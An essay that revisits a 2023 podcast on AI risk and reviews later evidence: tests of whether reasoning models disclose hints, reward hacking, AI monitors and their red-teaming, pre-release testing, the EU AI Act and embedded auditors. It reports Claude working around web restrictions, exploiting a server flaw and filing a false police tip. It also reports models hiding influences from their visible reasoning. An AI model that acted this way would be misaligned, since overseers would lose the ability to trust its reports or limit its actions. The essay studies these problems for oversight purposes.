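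The series also spends little time on how well people make the same decisions, although a recruiter's reasoning is hidden too. In a 2013 UN report that Rešlová also reproduces, Christof Heyns, an expert on unlawful killings, describes how defenders of lethal robots argue that the machines should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard". The standard isn't always high in hiring either, since Amazon's tool learned its preference for men from the company's own history. A company that replaced biased recruiters with an equally biased program might make nothing worse, although recruiters differ from one another and a single program can repeat the same mistake with every applicant.

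### Asking an AI about the risks

Piper says these systems are so opaque that people can't even ask one about the risks of its suggestions. Taken literally, this was wrong in 2023, because anyone could ask ChatGPT and get a fluent answer. She presumably meant that the answer might have nothing to do with how the system arrived at its suggestion. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 supports this point. Since 2023, developers have released many models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and this visible reasoning looks like the explanation she wanted.

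In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people can believe the reasoning a model writes out. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%.

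They also trained a model in settings much like the boat's, where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Models may leave out less on harder problems, where they need to write out their reasoning to reach an answer. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

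People can still get useful answers about risk from a model that misdescribes its own reasoning. Whether a plan would break a law or bankrupt a supplier is a fact about the plan, and a user can check it or ask a different model. Devost similarly expects intelligence analysts to write their own assessments and then ask an AI what is wrong with them, which requires less trust than asking it what to do. This won't help with dangers that neither the analyst nor the AI identifies, which are the ones that worry Piper most.

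### Reliance in 2026

Piper said in 2023 that many more companies would be using AI to make important decisions within a couple of years. By 2026, developers were also letting AI systems act on their own on the live internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

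IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall someone "matching the description in the area". The tip was false, and the police, in Philadelphia, complained that it had taken two months for anyone to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

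The workarounds resemble the boat going in circles more than Piper's story about advice. Claude had a task, met a restriction and found a way past it that nobody had intended. No manager accepted a strange recommendation too readily. The episode mostly imagines AI as an adviser whose suggestions a sceptical person can refuse. When an AI acts on its own, people may only find out afterwards, so these cases support the warning about late discovery better than the one about gullible users.

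The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a much more serious test. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

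Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, so the dispute also involved Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, supplies the model. He said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

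Armies have come to rely on AI, as Piper expected, but it is not yet clear that this reliance killed the children in Minab. Outdated intelligence can also mislead people who don't use AI, and if somebody gave warnings, then someone had noticed the danger. Amodei's point about the final decision is not very reassuring, though, because Uber's car also had a human who was supposed to step in. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people may have been checking them at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

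## The remedies the series weighed, and what became of them

After the break in the second episode, Hassenfeld asks Samuel what anyone can do about systems that are useful, hard to explain and spreading quickly. They soon put interpretability aside as too hard to rely on. In the rest of *The Black Box*, they consider whether AI could monitor AI, whether companies should have to prove their products safe, whether regulation would constrain those companies, and whether everyone should slow down. Companies and governments have since tried some version of nearly everything the two discuss.

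### Using AI to watch AI

Some researchers suggested that one AI could monitor another and alert people when it behaved erratically. Samuel finds this "a little bit circular", because the monitoring AI might trick people in the same way they feared the original would.

AI companies now do it anyway. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the AI agents the company uses internally. The first layer is a set of activation probes, similar to the linear probe that did so well in DeepMind's test. The layers above it are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these find.

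Samuel's objection hardly applies to the probes, which are too simple to have plans of their own. It also matters less for accidents like the boat's, since a monitor doesn't have to be trustworthy in every respect to notice that a boat is on fire. The objection is stronger against an AI reviewer that resembles the model it reviews. If one reviewer misses one harmful action in ten, adding a second, equally good reviewer would cut the misses to one in a hundred if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but would catch nothing more if it missed the same actions.

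OpenAI can check how well its monitors work by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also let two outside researchers try to defeat them for three weeks. One was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several gaps. The most obvious was that OpenAI had no monitor assigned to its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, so this gap wasn't caused by a monitor deliberately missing bad behavior. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest.

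The problem is less circular than Samuel suggests, because people can measure how often a monitor fails. But they can measure this only on failures that have already happened or that somebody thought to stage. And if models do more of their reasoning out of view, as the UK AI Security Institute reports, monitors will have less to read.

### Proof of safety before sale

Samuel thinks people have "unwittingly bought this premise" that AI companies can bring anything to market. Drug companies first need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and she asks why AI companies shouldn't need approval too. Hassenfeld replies that the FDA has an agreed way to test drugs, clinical trials, whereas AI researchers often learn what a model can do only after its release. If the experts don't know what a model can do, a company may be unable to prove anything about it to a regulator.

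Governments have since set up institutes that test models, sometimes before release. British and American institutes described one early case in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

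Hassenfeld is therefore wrong if he means that only the public can discover a dangerous ability, though such abilities are hard to foresee, as he says, since this one went from never working to working every time within a few models. The institute's test can show that a model is able to break in, but it can't show that a model is unable to, because a failed attempt may mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

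Drug trials have a milder form of this problem. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (at that rate, the chance of no cases is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%). The FDA approves drugs anyway, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. Approval has never meant proof of safety, so Hassenfeld holds AI to a higher standard than medicine meets. But a drug's later patients mostly resemble those in the trial, while people use chatbots for things no tester imagined. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes for OpenAI that some failures inevitably appear only in real use. Unlike drugs, models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses as a problem for its tests.

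OpenAI now agrees with much of what Samuel and Hassenfeld said. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

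Requiring this before training continues is stricter than requiring it before sale, but there is a good reason to do so. AI companies use their new models in their own work, often long before release, which drug companies don't do with unapproved drugs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise in that period. A model might, for instance, interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An FDA-style check of the finished product would come too late to address the risks of internal use and could easily miss those that depend on a company's procedures.

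### The European Union's attempt

Hassenfeld's example of promising regulation is the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament had voted for its own version five weeks before the episode came out. Samuel says the act would basically make companies prove that products for especially risky uses are safe. Hassenfeld mentions bias assessments and a requirement for human involvement.

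The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with those elements in it. It treats hiring tools as high-risk, so their makers must examine their training data for bias and design the tools so that people can oversee them. Article 14 addresses Piper's main worry by requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too readily on its output.

But the Act demands less than proof. The maker of a hiring tool does its own assessment, and no agency like the FDA has to review the evidence before the tool is sold. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, although the series was concerned about armies as well as companies.

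Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A company in Europe can therefore still buy a hiring tool whose maker doesn't have to meet any of the Act's high-risk duties, more than three years after the episode praised the draft.

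The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, which is very close to Hassenfeld's objection about the lack of agreed trials. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban is already in effect, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Legislators can ban a particular use without first agreeing on how to measure a model's safety.

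### Auditors inside the companies

Hassenfeld's other doubt about regulation is that it has rarely held big technology companies to account. In 2023, OpenAI was publicly asking for more regulation. Samuel's "cynical read" is that a company can appear to accept regulation while keeping control of its data and avoiding transparency and external auditors. She notes that Mark Zuckerberg had also told Washington that Facebook wanted rules.

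By late 2026, two of the leading companies had invited auditors in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

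OpenAI followed a month later with narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) as assessors. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people get "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

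Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised more than this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a generally welcoming post, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

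The most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Apollo considers potentially the most dangerous. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will get Transluce's full findings, so at least someone besides the company's managers will see them.

METR's first reports from Anthropic, published on 5 November, are a fair test of Samuel's cynical reading. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor that existed only for show would probably not have published that second judgment.

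The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies seem to have more to hide when they give assessors deeper access, for both good and bad reasons.

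A committee of British MPs asked about the basis for the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to give them the full report or the omitted information. White conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees are based. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic seven weeks after Gyges wrote,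 which suggests that these ties don't prevent criticism but doesn't answer the point about authority. Samuel wanted external auditors and there are now some, but they work at the companies' invitation, and the companies still control much of what the public learns.

### Slowing down

Samuel would most like AI companies to slow down. She says they are rushing towards more advanced systems when nobody knows how the current ones work. Hassenfeld adds that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Instagram took two and a half months and Twitter two years. Companies could stop making AI more powerful for a few years, or continue the research but delay commercial release. A government could also restrict the supply of computer chips, or give more money to academics, who have less reason to hurry.

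Delaying release would give employers and armies less AI to rely on, and that reliance is the danger Piper describes. But if researchers learn what a model can do only after the public has it, a delay would also mean losing some knowledge. Releasing a model to a small group first would be a reasonable compromise. Halting development would give researchers time to study existing models, but it would need much wider agreement, because any company that carried on would get ahead.

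Samuel does not want a complete stop. Hassenfeld raises the idea by mentioning an essay in Time in which "one major AI researcher" called for an indefinite ban on AI research. The essay is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). Yudkowsky does ask for an indefinite, worldwide ban with no exceptions for governments or armies, but on large training runs rather than all AI research. The episode also leaves out his reason, which is that he expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions. He writes that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

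Hassenfeld had set superintelligent machines aside at the start of the episode, so listeners heard Yudkowsky's proposed ban without the danger it was meant to prevent. This makes the proposal easier to dismiss. Samuel objects that a ban would give up new drugs, cures for diseases and economic growth that could relieve poverty. Those are excellent reasons to keep going if the likely harms are unfair hiring and badly chosen military targets, but they would not persuade someone who expects human extinction, because no one would be left to benefit.

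Samuel cites human cloning and certain genetic experiments as evidence that people can hold back a technology, saying society has avoided them because they seem a bad idea. The precedent is real but rather weak, because few people want a clone and armies don't expect to need them. AI could bring large profits and, as Piper says, a battlefield advantage, so a country that held back would have to trust its rivals to do the same. But AI might be easier to restrain in one way, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are harder to conceal than a small laboratory.

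By September 2026, people who ran leading AI companies were themselves arguing for restraint. Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in the plan, since no company will slow down for long if it cannot check that others have. OpenAI had also, on its own, paused the training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

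Two weeks is far short of the few years Samuel had in mind, and other evidence suggests the race has sped up. In the letter to MPs, White repeats METR's finding that Anthropic's models are probably getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in AI research. White says this speed is why Amodei called for pacing. It also means that whoever voluntarily slows down first would fall further behind.

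An agreement among the companies would spread that cost, but it could be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law exists to stop rivals from jointly withholding something customers would otherwise get, and a joint slowdown would do that whatever the motive. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. A law that bound every company would avoid this problem, and White reports that Amodei has since proposed legislation with a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

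Governments have so far talked more about control than about speed. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). He wants an international compact covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Earlier that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

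None of this limits how fast anyone may train or release a model. It could still ease the rivalry Piper describes, because each government could more easily restrain its own companies and generals if it believed the other was doing the same. The two countries would need a written agreement for that, and a way to check that both were keeping to it.
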